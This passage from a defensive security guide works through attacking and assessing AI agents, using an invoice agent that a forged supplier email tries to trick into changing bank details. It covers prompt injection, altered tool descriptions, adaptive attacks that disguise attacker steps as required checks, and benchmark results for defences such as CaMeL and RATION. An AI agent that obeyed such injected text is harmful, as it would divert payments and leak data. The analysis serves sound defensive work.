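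Bharti tested whether security teams could save effort by rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Few servers had an earlier description change to rank them by, and the ranking can't include new servers, which made up about half of all the servers that changed. Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and reviewing the whole list periodically.

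The same approach suits the rest of the agent. Software can compare hashes each time the agent starts, especially if the company keeps a machine-readable record of the agent's parts, so people need to look only when a hash has changed.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Tool's description, inputs or host changes | Block the tool until someone has compared the old and new versions |
| Company adds or updates a tool or skill | Read all of its files and recheck how its abilities combine with existing ones |
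| Agent tries to save a standing instruction from outside text | Hold the entry until someone has checked its source |
| Model or prompt changes | Repeat the attack tests before release |
| New people can write to a content source | Update the list of writers |
| Account gains a permission | Recheck the combinations |

The number of alarms from changed registry descriptions is manageable, since at Bharti's average rate 20 servers would together produce little more than one change a month. Memory is more likely to produce too many alarms to read, because an agent may save entries all day. The invoice agent could run without memory, since the orders, payment rules and supplier records are already in other systems, where the company can control who edits them.

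Pinning versions reduces alarms but also delays security fixes, as the many outdated n8n servers show. The company therefore has to set aside time to review and install updates, or it will avoid unexpected changes but keep known flaws. It also needs some scheduled checks, because a tool that changes its behavior but not its description triggers none of these events. Rerunning the saved test inputs every week would catch some of those tools, though not one that behaves normally whenever it is tested.

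## Mapping an agent's attack surface step by step

To work out what the false Alder invoice could lead to, an assessor has to combine what the mail administrator, the owner of the supplier database and the agent's developer each know. The procedure below uses this information to find source-to-action paths, which run from a content source, through the model, to a consequential action.

| Step | Result |
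|---|---|
| Find the agents | Every agent that runs, registered or not |
| Record each one | Owner, credentials, tools, content sources, memory and approval rules |
| Mark the writers | People whose text can reach each source |
| Mark the actions | Consequential actions and exit channels |
| Draw the paths | Each source joined to each action it could influence |
| Cut paths | A shorter list, with a business reason for every path that stays |

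### Finding the agents

An assessor can start with the company's list of approved agents, but the list may be incomplete. Keren Katz of the security company Tenable, who co-led OWASP's list of agent risks, says companies are exposed to attacks "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments" (OWASP, 2025). The assessor can look for unlisted agents in the company's software, OAuth and payment records, and in the settings of its business applications.

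Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents and periodically comparing it with the agents that are running. If R is the set of registered agents and L the set of live ones, the comparison gives

L − R = agents that run without being registered

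R − L = registered agents that no longer run.

Every agent in L − R needs an owner or has to be shut down. The company should revoke the credentials of each agent in R − L, unless the agent is waiting for an occasional task such as a quarterly report.

The guidance also advises companies to deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. That stops an unregistered agent with its own key, but not one that uses an employee's login.

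### One record per agent

For the invoice agent, the record fits on one page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named manager in finance |
| Credentials | One service account with seven grants |
| Tools | Four that read company systems; one each to fetch web addresses, send email and change bank details |
| Content sources | Public mailbox, supplier portal, web pages, staff wiki, supplier database |
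| Memory | None between sessions |
| Approval rules | None |

The owner should be a person because somebody has to decide later whether the agent still needs each tool. The entry on approvals should include who approves an action and which program enforces the rule.

The assessor then adds the writers of each source, including people whose text is copied into it, and marks the three consequential actions. The assessor also marks sending email and fetching web addresses as exit channels.

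The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise companies to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is easy to misjudge. A clerk can restore Alder's old account number in seconds, but the company may never recover a payment already sent to the impostor. The assessor should therefore rate the consequences of a change as well as the change to the record.

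### Configuration files and logs

Configuration files are usually the quickest way to fill in the record. They list the agent's standing instructions, its credentials, and the tools and MCP servers a developer connected. But they may not show what an outside server currently offers, and if a supplier hosts the agent, the company may not have the files.

Logs record what the agent has done and can be compared with its configuration. A tool that is in the configuration but not in several months of logs is a candidate for removal. However, its absence proves little if the tool is rarely needed. For example, a tool for updating suppliers' bank details may go unused for long periods because a supplier may change banks only once in ten years. If the logs contain an action that the configuration doesn't allow for, either the record is wrong or somebody else is using the agent's credential.

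It also matters which program writes the log. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends relying on logs from the systems an agent acts on, and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. He sells security services, but the advice is sound. The supplier database records a change of bank details whether or not the agent's software reports it, and the company keeps that log even when a supplier runs the agent.

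### Questioning an agent from outside

An assessor who has no configuration files or logs can ask the agent what it can do. *Interrogators* (Samson, 2025), published by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, presents Agent Interrogator, a free program that automates this. The program asks about the agent's general capabilities, then about the specific tools behind each one. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the tests, writes the questions and interprets the answers.

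Samson tested the program on three versions of a deliberately vulnerable banking agent, with 20 runs on each. One version had two banking functions, and another had those plus Gmail tools from an MCP server. The third had no tools, to check whether the program would report tools that didn't exist.

| Target | Result over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Two banking functions | Each found in 19 runs |
| Banking and Gmail tools | First nine functions found in every run |
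| Same agent, removing a label from an email | Found in 75% of runs |
| Same agent, removing a label from a conversation | Found in 55% of runs |
| Same agent, replying to an email | Found in 45% of runs |
| No tools | No invented tools in any run |

The average understates how much the missed tools matter. The email reply tool is an exit channel, and a single run would probably have missed it. Samson attributes the falling rates to the tests' limit of five rounds of questions. A higher limit costs more but should find more tools. Repeating the interrogation also helps. Five independent runs would all miss the reply tool only about 5% of the time, though in practice the runs may tend to miss the same tools.

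The program sometimes recorded the same tool twice or garbled its name, and it doesn't question other agents that its target uses as tools. The tests covered only one family of agents, built to be easy to attack. A well-defended agent might refuse to describe its tools, so a refusal doesn't mean it has none. Even a complete list of tools wouldn't show who can write to the content they return. Questioning is therefore most useful as a check on the configuration, since a tool that appears only in the agent's answers needs an explanation.

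### A bill of materials for agents

A shared format makes it easier to compare records between agents and over time. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, and related formats for AI describe models and their training data. None of these formats was designed to show what an agent is allowed to do. For example, an SBOM can show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent is allowed to email a stranger without approval.

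*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's owner and purpose, model, prompts, tools, memory, credentials, approval rules, connections to other agents, and logs. Prompts can be recorded as hashes, so a company can detect edits without publishing the text. A field can be marked "unknown", which is more useful to a reviewer than a guess.

They filled in the format for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as tool poisoning and missing approval. For each category, they decided which fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. Unsafe external actions, for instance, required fields for a tool's side effects and for approvals. They then checked which formats contained those fields.

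| Format | Applicable risk categories visible |
|---|---|
| SBOM | 10.5% |
| Bill of materials for AI models | 20.9% |
| AgentRiskBOM | 100.0% |

The 100% result was nearly guaranteed, because Dutta and Moharir chose the categories, decided which fields counted as visibility and designed the format that contains those fields. No reviewers took part, so the test can't show whether people notice more risks with the format. The low figure for SBOMs is more informative because it confirms that a company can't use an SBOM as a record of an agent's authority, although SBOMs were never meant for that.

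A second test has the same weakness. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or disabling a log, and their comparison program identified all of them. But the program compares only the records, so it would miss a tool that a developer connected without updating them. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

Dutta and Moharir's results for the agents themselves are more useful. Seven of the 13 combined a high degree of autonomy with powerful tools. Coding agents had the best average score for keeping enough evidence to reconstruct an incident, at only 34.6 out of 100. The scale is the researchers' own, and a second risk formula they tried gave agents the same risk label as the first only 46% of the time, so a company should use the scores for little more than deciding which agent to examine first.

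The format has trust labels for the documents an agent retrieves, but its published field groups don't include a list of who writes those documents. An assessor might label the staff wiki "trusted" because only employees can edit it, and an outsider's email pasted into the wiki would then be labeled trusted too. The invoice agent's record therefore also needs to list the writers.

### What official guidance asks an assessor to record

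The joint guidance recommends keeping much of this record, including registries of agents and third-party components, an allow list of tools and their versions, and logs of tool calls, retrieved information, memory use and privilege changes. It also recommends assessing agents within existing security programs, since agents run on ordinary software and networks.

In one of its scenarios, which resembles the invoice agent's, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when first deploying it. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and leaves logs that look legitimate. The guidance presents this as a failure of privileges and trust. The impostor would exploit the same privileges by email, without compromising any tool.

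The guidance warns that a web search can introduce injected instructions, and says that agents should consider how far to trust a source when they make decisions. But it does not tell assessors to list who can write to each source, so an assessor could follow it closely and still record the public mailbox as one more data connection.

Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Letting an agent change suppliers' bank details without supervision goes against that advice. To follow it, a company would have to stop the agent from making those changes or put a person in charge of them.

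*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten categories of risk, with real incidents as examples. The list works well as a check on a finished record. If the record doesn't cover memory, for example, the memory poisoning category should prompt the assessor to ask about it. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

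An assessor who uses the categories in place of a map of the agent can miss an attack path. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the GitHub attack, in which Claude published private data after reading a stranger's issue, as an example of a supply-chain vulnerability. An assessor who looked for a tampered component would find none, because the danger came from the combination of permissions.

NIST's work concentrates on identity. In a February concept paper, it asked which metadata should define an agent's identity and whether that identity should persist or belong to a single task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST received more than 600 responses and published ten design principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles,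 each agent should have a distinct identity traceable to whoever launched it, minimal and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and it hasn't yet published its practical guide.

| Part of the record | Joint guidance | Related OWASP category | NIST's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and owner | Registry, compared with live agents | Rogue agents | Identity traceable to whoever launched it |
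| Credentials | Separate keys or certificates for each agent | Identity and privilege abuse | Minimal, temporary, revocable access |
| Tools | Allow list with versions | Tool misuse; supply-chain vulnerabilities | Controls that depend on the agent's tools and skills |
| Content sources | Trust level of each source | Goal hijack | Protection against injected text that expands access |
| Approvals | Rules set by designers or operators | Human-agent trust exploitation | People involved when stakes rise |

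More detailed NIST controls for agents are not ready. NIST plans additions to its SP 800-53 catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents, but the updates on *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* list nothing between a January outline on another subject and a name change in October.

NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA also published practices for incidents on 16 October, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents. Their term "SI control incident" covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the definition treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. A bank change prompted by the false Alder invoice would therefore fall outside the definition, so a company using it for its own records would need another category for such cases.

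### Counting the paths

Once the record is complete, the assessor draws a line from every content source to every consequential action. All of the invoice agent's sources can enter the same context as all of its tools, so the number of paths is

sources × actions = 5 × 3 = 15.

Outsiders can write directly to three of the sources, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 paths. If staff paste suppliers' emails into the wiki, outsiders can reach a fourth source and the number rises to 12.

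If an agent did different work in separate sessions, with no memory or other text passing between them, the assessor would multiply the number of inputs by the number of actions within each session and add the results. A session that read only web pages and could only send email would contribute one path.

The drawing can also show longer routes that the multiplication leaves out. The invoice agent might email a summary to a clerk, who pastes it into the wiki, where the agent reads it next month. Text from the mailbox would then reach the agent again through a source that seems to belong to the staff. The assessor should draw a line back to the agent from any action whose result it might later read.

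The total depends on how finely the assessor divides the tools, and it does not measure risk. Splitting "send email" into one tool for staff and another for suppliers would add five paths without giving the agent any new ability. The count is useful because it makes the list complete. Somebody in finance has to look at "public mailbox to bank details" and either justify it or remove it.

### What each cut costs

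The finance department considers three changes in turn. In the table, a path counts as unapproved if the agent can complete the action without a person's consent.

| Version of the agent | Unapproved paths | From sources outsiders write to directly | Also counting text pasted into the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| No web fetching | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Approval for bank changes as well | 4 | 2 | 3 |
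| Email only to staff as well | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Removing the web tool has the largest effect because it removes both a source (web pages) and an action (fetching them), leaving four sources and two actions. This causes little disruption, since the agent uses the web only for occasional tasks, such as confirming a supplier's address, which a clerk can do instead. If finance needed many such checks, it could allow requests only to one official company register. That would block most of the ways data could leave through web requests, but the register would still be a content source, and suppliers may write some of its entries themselves.

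If bank changes require approval, sending email is the only action left that doesn't, and four paths lead to it. Suppose the company handles three bank changes a week, and a clerk needs 15 minutes to call each supplier on a number already on file. The calls would take 45 minutes a week, and suppliers would face a delay when the clerk is away.

The company should enforce this rule in the supplier database. The agent's service account could then only propose changes to bank details, and the database would apply them only after a clerk approved them from her own account. If the agent's scaffolding merely displayed a confirmation box, anyone who stole the service account's credential could bypass the box and change the details directly.

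Limiting email to staff addresses leaves the count at four, because the agent can still send email, but an outsider can no longer have the agent send him other suppliers' bank details directly. The agent can't ask a supplier about a missing order number either, so a clerk has to forward the question. If suppliers send 20 unclear invoices a day, forwarding these questions could take more time than the bank approvals. The company also has to make sure that no permitted staff address forwards mail outside, and send the agent's messages as plain text so that data can't leak through a remote image.

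With all three changes, the agent no longer completes the trifecta by any direct route, but an outsider can still influence what the agent tells the staff.

### Why approvals fail

A path that requires a person's approval is still part of the attack surface. In its August post on agents' credentials, NIST warned that people who get frequent requests begin to approve them by reflex, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. NIST compares this to the fatigue that leads people to accept repeated login prompts on their phones. It adds that heavy reliance on approvals can weaken accountability, since the records will show that a person approved a request even if she barely read it.

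For the invoice agent, this is a reason to require approval for three bank changes a week but not for 200 routine emails a day. As an alternative, NIST suggests a "flight plan", a range of actions that people approve in advance, with software that stops the agent if it goes outside that range. The plan for an ordinary invoice could let the agent read the order and the supplier's record and email the result to finance, but a bank change would be outside the plan.

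Approval requests can also mislead people when they are rare. OWASP's category for human-agent trust exploitation covers cases where a confident, polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action. In the email, the impostor claims that the finance manager has already agreed, and the agent may repeat this in its summary. The approval screen should therefore show the old and new account numbers and the source of the request, and leave out the agent's opinion of whether the request is genuine. The joint guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker could first persuade the agent that the account change doesn't need approval.

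### Separating untrusted text from tool use

Each cut so far removes something useful or adds work for a person. Separation designs try to keep both the source and the action while preventing the source's text from determining which action the agent takes. CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, is the best-known example.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without reading any outside content. A quarantined model reads the outside content, but it has no tools and can only return values the plan specifies, such as an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software runs the plan and checks each tool call.

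If a clerk asks such a system to match Alder's invoice to an order, the plan contains steps to read the message, extract the number, find the order and compare the amounts. The sentence about new bank details can't add a fifth step, because the model that wrote the plan never received it. The sentence may influence the quarantined model, but that model can't change the record.

A plan alone isn't enough when the task really is to change bank details. The plan would then include that step, and the account number would come from the impostor's email. To catch this, the software has to track where each value came from, an approach called information-flow control that goes back to work by Dorothy Denning in the 1970s. Let S(v) be the set of sources that influenced a value *v*. If a program calculates *v* from other values, then

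S(v) = the union of S(u) over all values u used to produce v.

Each tool *t* has a set A(t) of sources that may supply its arguments, and the software allows the call only if

S(v) ⊆ A(t).

If the software accepts new account numbers only from entries by finance staff, it blocks any number from the public mailbox, however convincing the email and even if a genuine supplier sent it. The rule doesn't establish whether Alder has changed banks, so the company still needs the clerk's phone call to check. The rule does guarantee that nobody can avoid that call by writing a more persuasive email.

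### Current results for separation designs

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent comparison of defences. It tests 13 existing defences and its own on four collections of simulated tasks and attacks, three of which are in the table. "Attacks" is the percentage of attacked runs in which the attacker achieved their goal, and "tasks" is the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked.

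| Defence | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks | DTap attacks | DTap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 86.0 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 38.7 | 80.7 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 | 42.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 68.7 |
| Twin Agent | 0.7 | 51.4 | 0.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 62.5 |
| Progent | 7.1 | 80.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 77.1 |
| DRIFT | 9.2 | 73.1 | 5.4 | 36.7 | 29.2 | 67.5 |
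| RATION | 0.0 | 83.6 | 1.4 | 63.3 | 16.5 | 80.4 |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but halved the number of tasks the agent completed. Twin Agent, a later design that also separates privileges, completed slightly more tasks. AgentDyn's tasks require an agent to change its plan as it learns more, and the agent completed none of them with CaMeL. The low rate of successful attacks on that test is therefore little evidence that CaMeL can protect a working agent. On DTap, whose attacks come from an automated attacker instead of fixed templates, CaMeL prevented only about a quarter of the attacks that succeeded without a defence.

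Progent and DRIFT check tool calls against rules instead of fully isolating outside text. On AgentDojo, they kept the agent more useful than full isolation did but let more attacks through. RATION takes limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum payment, and blocks any call that breaks them. It also learns from earlier runs which tools similar tasks use and how many calls they make. If a run exceeds the usual numbers, it holds the next call and prompts the agent to reconsider.

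RATION has the best overall results in the table, but the researchers who ran the comparison were also the ones proposing it. Most of them work at Perplexity, an AI company, and they had to rebuild some of the rival defences. They ran DTap with GPT-5.4 and the other tests with the older GPT-4.1, partly because enough attacks still succeeded against these models to measure the defences. The numbers RATION treats as normal came from other tasks in the same collection, so a company with more varied work might get worse results.

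Attacks designed specifically against RATION succeeded more often. In DTap's telecom tasks, the strongest method raised the success rate from 6.4% to 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks used altered tool descriptions, and restoring the approved descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2%. The hashes that detect changed descriptions are therefore useful even to a company with a separation design.

RATION would be a poor fit for the invoice agent as built. It assumes a trusted user whose request states the limits, whereas this agent starts work when a stranger's email arrives. Counting calls wouldn't help much either, because the impostor needs only one bank change, which is a normal number.

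A fixed plan fits better, since most invoices need the same few steps. The agent could read the invoice with a quarantined model, compare the extracted values with the order, and send finance a standard message with the invoice number, the amounts and the result. The drawback is that a clerk would have to handle unusual cases, such as part deliveries and credit notes, whenever the plan had no step for them. The two direct paths from outsiders to staff email would remain, but they would carry a few numbers instead of sentences. An impostor could still send a false amount, but could no longer have the agent tell the clerk that the finance manager had approved it.

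## Testing and scoring the paths that remain

With all three changes (no web tool, email only to staff, and a clerk's approval for bank changes), an outsider's email can still make the invoice agent propose a false bank change or mislead a clerk. The map of paths shows that these attacks are possible, but the company has to run tests to estimate how often they would work.

### Setting up a test

A test needs a forbidden outcome that anyone can check afterwards. "The agent obeys an attacker" is too vague. On the path from the public mailbox to the bank-change tool, the forbidden outcome might be that Alder Paper's account number changes with no clerk's approval on file. On the path to staff email, it might be that the agent tells a clerk that somebody has verified the new number. A forbidden outcome can also be the combined effect of several actions. Du and colleagues give the example of an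 injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

The tester then emails the attack to the public mailbox from an outside account, as a real attacker would. Pasting the text into a chat with the agent would skip the spam filter and the code that turns messages into context, and either could change the result. To avoid diverting real money, the company can use a copy of the supplier database with payments switched off.

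Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running each case several times, because an agent may react differently to the same text. They also recommend resetting the agent between trials, because a message left over from one trial could influence the next. The model, its settings, the prompt and the tools should stay the same throughout, or the tester can't tell which version a result describes.

The tester should judge each trial by its recorded effects in the supplier database and the mail server. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise testers never to let a system grade itself. A simple program can compare account numbers, but deciding whether an email falsely claims verification takes judgment. If a tester needs a language model for this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend using an independent one and having people check perhaps 10–20% of its decisions.

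The tester also needs control runs, in which the agent does the same work without an attack. In their OpenClaw experiments, Jamshidi and colleagues recorded attack "success" in 31–37% of runs with an injection and 7–10% of runs without one. They attributed the latter to ordinary errors. Without the controls, they would have attributed the full 31–37% to the attack. Control runs also reveal when an agent passes every security test only because it refuses every invoice. In attacked runs, the tester should record separately whether the agent did its proper job, since it can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run.

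Some barriers can be tested in a few trials. The database's approval rule is ordinary code, so the tester can log in with the service account, try to change an account number directly and see whether the database refuses. The model's behavior varies from run to run, so testing it takes many more trials.

### What a clean result proves

By the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker with an independent 1% chance each time succeeds at least once in 100 attempts with probability

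1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A test report should therefore state how many attempts the attacker may make.

A test with no successes doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

For 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. Pandey and colleagues read 140 harmless-looking skills in full, found no missed threats, and report the same kind of bound, about 2.1%.

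| Trials with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,800 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column is a worst case, since the true rate may be far below the bound. But to be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a company would need about 5,800 trials on that path without a successful attack. This is a good reason to protect bank details with a database rule and a phone call rather than rely on the model's resistance.

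### Trials that are not independent

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the tester sends 60 different emails five times each, for 300 trials, and the attack succeeds four times, a rate of 1.3% per trial. If the four successes came from four different emails, each of those emails works occasionally. If all four came from one email, an impostor who found that wording would succeed about four times in five. The tester should therefore report results for each email as well as the total.

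Repeating a single email 300 times would be even worse. If one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do, a tester who picks one at random will probably see all 300 attempts fail and wrongly conclude that the agent is also safe against new wordings.

Results for one agent are also a poor guide to what several will do together. If seven OpenClaw agents failed independently, a majority vote would cut the compromise rate from 24% to about 6%. When Jamshidi and colleagues tested such a vote, they measured 48%. Shared weaknesses can't explain the whole difference. Seven agents that each fail in 24% of runs average 1.68 failures per run, so four or more can fail together in at most 1.68 ÷ 4 = 42% of runs. Either the agents were individually weaker in that experiment or one of the figures is wrong. A company that adds a second agent as a check should test the two together, because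 multiplying their separate failure rates could badly underestimate the risk.

### Attackers who adapt

A bound of 1% applies only to attacks like those in the test, but an attacker can study the defence and write a different kind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) gives the clearest evidence of how much this matters. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users' attempts to get forbidden answers, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

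Two of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text and tells the model to pay it extra attention, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo test collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The researchers then used a program that repeatedly generated variations of an attack, scored them and built on the best ones. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

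One of the successful attacks presented the attacker's steps as a check the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. Prompt Sandwiching offers little protection against this, because an agent trying to finish the user's task has more reason to complete the supposed check.

These attackers were probably stronger than the impostor. The researchers gave them a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. The impostor gets no score after each email, and because the agent can email only staff, he may learn only whether a payment arrives. So neither the 95% nor the 1% from a fixed list is an estimate of his chances. Those depend on his effort, so a test report should state how much effort the tester made and whether the tester knew the defence.

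*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that a company could use on its own agent. The program starts with simple injections and records which tools the agent calls in response. If an injection fails but produces a new sequence of tool calls, the program keeps and revises it, often by making the attacker's task look like a necessary part of the user's. With the invoice agent, the program would keep an email that failed but got the agent to look up Alder's record for the first time.

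With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, this method was 33% more effective at finding injection flaws than testing without access to the tool calls. On OpenClaw, it started from ten malicious skills and found working variants of all ten with Kimi-K2.5 and of nine with Opus 4.6. Two honest testers can therefore report quite different rates for the same agent. The company's tester has an advantage over the impostor, who can't see the tool calls, so the test is suitably cautious.

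RATION, the defence that Du and colleagues propose, also let through more attacks when an automated attacker wrote them, although those tests used different models as well.

### Two measures of an agent's behavior

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several measures that a company could calculate from an agent's logs and its map of paths. The simplest is the Unsafe Action Rate, the share of test scenarios in which the agent takes an action that breaks the policy:

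Unsafe Action Rate = scenarios with a violation ÷ all scenarios.

This rate is easy to understand but easy to distort. Its definition allows both attacked and ordinary scenarios. If the agent breaks the policy in 5 of 50 attacked scenarios, its rate is 10%. Adding 50 ordinary scenarios without a violation halves that to 5%, although the agent hasn't changed. The rate also rises with the number of attempts per scenario if the tester counts a violation whenever any attempt succeeds. A diverted payment counts the same as a misfiled email unless the company calculates separate rates for different kinds of violation, as the paper allows.

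A related measure, the Policy Adherence Rate, is the share of all actions that comply with the policy. It is less useful for rare, expensive mistakes. If an agent makes 20 tool calls while handling an invoice, and the only one that breaks the policy sends Alder's payments to a thief, its adherence rate is still 95%.

The Privilege Escalation Distance measures how many steps separate an attacker's text from a powerful action. The analyst draws the stages of the system as points and the ways in which one can influence another as arrows. If *U* is the set of untrusted inputs and *V* the set of privileged actions, then

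distance = the smallest number of arrows from any *u* in *U* to any *v* in *V*.

A larger distance is supposed to mean more barriers. The invoice agent as first built has a two-step path, from the email to the model and then to the bank-change tool. Adding an approval between the model and the tool makes it three steps.

The approval could be a box that a busy clerk clicks by reflex or a phone call to Alder on a number already on file, and the distance is three in both cases. The distance for the agent as a whole could also stay at two, because the definition takes the shortest path and the email-sending tool is still two steps from the mailbox. The analyst should at least calculate a separate distance for each action.

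The definition gives every arrow the same length "unless otherwise specified", so an analyst could choose more informative lengths, such as −ln(q), where *q* is the chance that an attack gets through that step. Adding these lengths amounts to multiplying the chances, so the shortest path is the one most likely to work. Suppose 5% of attacks get past the model, a reflexive clerk would approve 90% of those, and a clerk who phones would approve 1% of them.

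| Barrier after the model | Steps | Chance that an attack gets through | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5% | 3.0 |
| Approval by reflex | 3 | 4.5% | 3.1 |
| Phone call | 3 | 0.05% | 7.6 |

The weighted distance separates the weak barrier from the strong one only because someone has supplied the percentages. Each percentage has to apply to attacks that have already passed the earlier steps, because an email persuasive enough to fool the model may also be more likely to fool a clerk.

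Another of the paper's measures, Time-to-Contain, may be more useful to the finance department. It is the time from the start of an incident until somebody or something stops it. The company can measure it in drills by planting a harmless false change and timing the response. If payments go out every Friday, a change that staff reliably catch within a day will seldom cost the company money unless it happens just before the payment run.

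### Scores that combine ratings

OWASP is developing a scoring system called AIVSS, which adjusts a CVSS severity score for the abilities of an agent. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version in March. The security company Spektion works through an example with a flaw that has a CVSS score of 6.0. The agent gets 7 out of 10 for factors that make an attack on it more dangerous, which becomes 0.70. A multiplier of 0.97 reflects that researchers have demonstrated an attack, and one of 0.83 reflects partial mitigation:

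uplift = (10 − 6.0) × 0.70 × 0.97 = 2.716

score = (6.0 + 2.716) × 0.83 = 7.2.

The invoice agent's software has no known flaw, so an assessor would have to invent a starting score for the route through the mailbox. With the other inputs unchanged, a starting score of 3 gives a final score of 6.4, and a starting score of 8 gives 7.8. The formula therefore reduces the effect of a large disagreement between assessors, but it also gives similar scores to very different problems. The mitigation multiplier matters more for the company's decision. If assessors treat both the reflexive click and the phone call as partial mitigation, the two will have the same effect on the final score.

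OWASP's document includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale ranks things, but the gaps between ratings may be unequal, so an agent that scores 8 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 4.

The document ranks ten core risks by severity, based on expert judgment. Tool misuse comes first and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions comes last, although the false Alder invoice is an example of both. By contrast, Dehghantanha and Homayoun found a consensus across studies that prompt injection is the main way to enable other attacks. OWASP acknowledges that its categories overlap, so a low rank doesn't justify leaving a category's paths untested.

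The score in the OpenClaw study includes a measured success rate. For each way into the system, Jamshidi and colleagues multiply four numbers between 0 and 1, and then add up the results:

score = sum of (probability × impact × privilege gain × persistence).

Probability is the share of attack trials that succeed, and impact is the share of the system's resources that a successful attack reaches. Privilege gain compares the system's privileges after the attack with those before it, and persistence reflects how long the weakness stays open.

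The false Alder invoice fits this formula badly. The service account has the same permissions before and after the theft, because the impostor uses authority that the agent already had. If an analyst scores "no gain" as 0, the product is 0, and the theft adds nothing to the score no matter how often it succeeds.

Jamshidi and colleagues report the entropy of the sum rather than the sum itself. Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread over the different ways into the system, and it rose from 0.42 in ordinary use to 0.71 under attack. They interpret the rise as risk spreading across more of the system's boundaries. Entropy can show that spread but not how large the risk is, because multiplying every term by ten would leave it unchanged. An agent whose entire risk came from one disastrous path would have an entropy of 0.

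The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) also uses attack tests. It scores models, MCP servers and agents by impact, likelihood and attack success rates. Such a score has a firmer basis than expert ratings alone, but it depends on how hard the testers tried.

### Whether the scores predict incidents

To show that a score predicts incidents, researchers would have to score many agents and then record which ones attackers compromised. The evidence for the scores discussed here does not come from studies of this kind.

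Jamshidi and colleagues ran 800 trials per configuration, but all were simulated attacks on one system. They acknowledge that their attacker may not represent one who fully adapts. They also tested whether stronger attackers cause larger unintended gains in privilege, but found only a weak correlation (0.235) across nine data points, which could easily be due to chance. OWASP's experts and its survey of contributors can show how far specialists agree, but agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right.

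Pandey and colleagues compared an exposure score from 0 to 10 with their scanner's verdicts on 6,309 skills. All 338 skills that the scanner judged suspicious or malicious had at least medium exposure. This is weak support for the score, because the same scanner produced both the score and the verdicts, and the verdicts don't measure whether a skill harmed anyone. At least 1,250 skills had an elevated capability, such as running commands, but an exposure score of zero.

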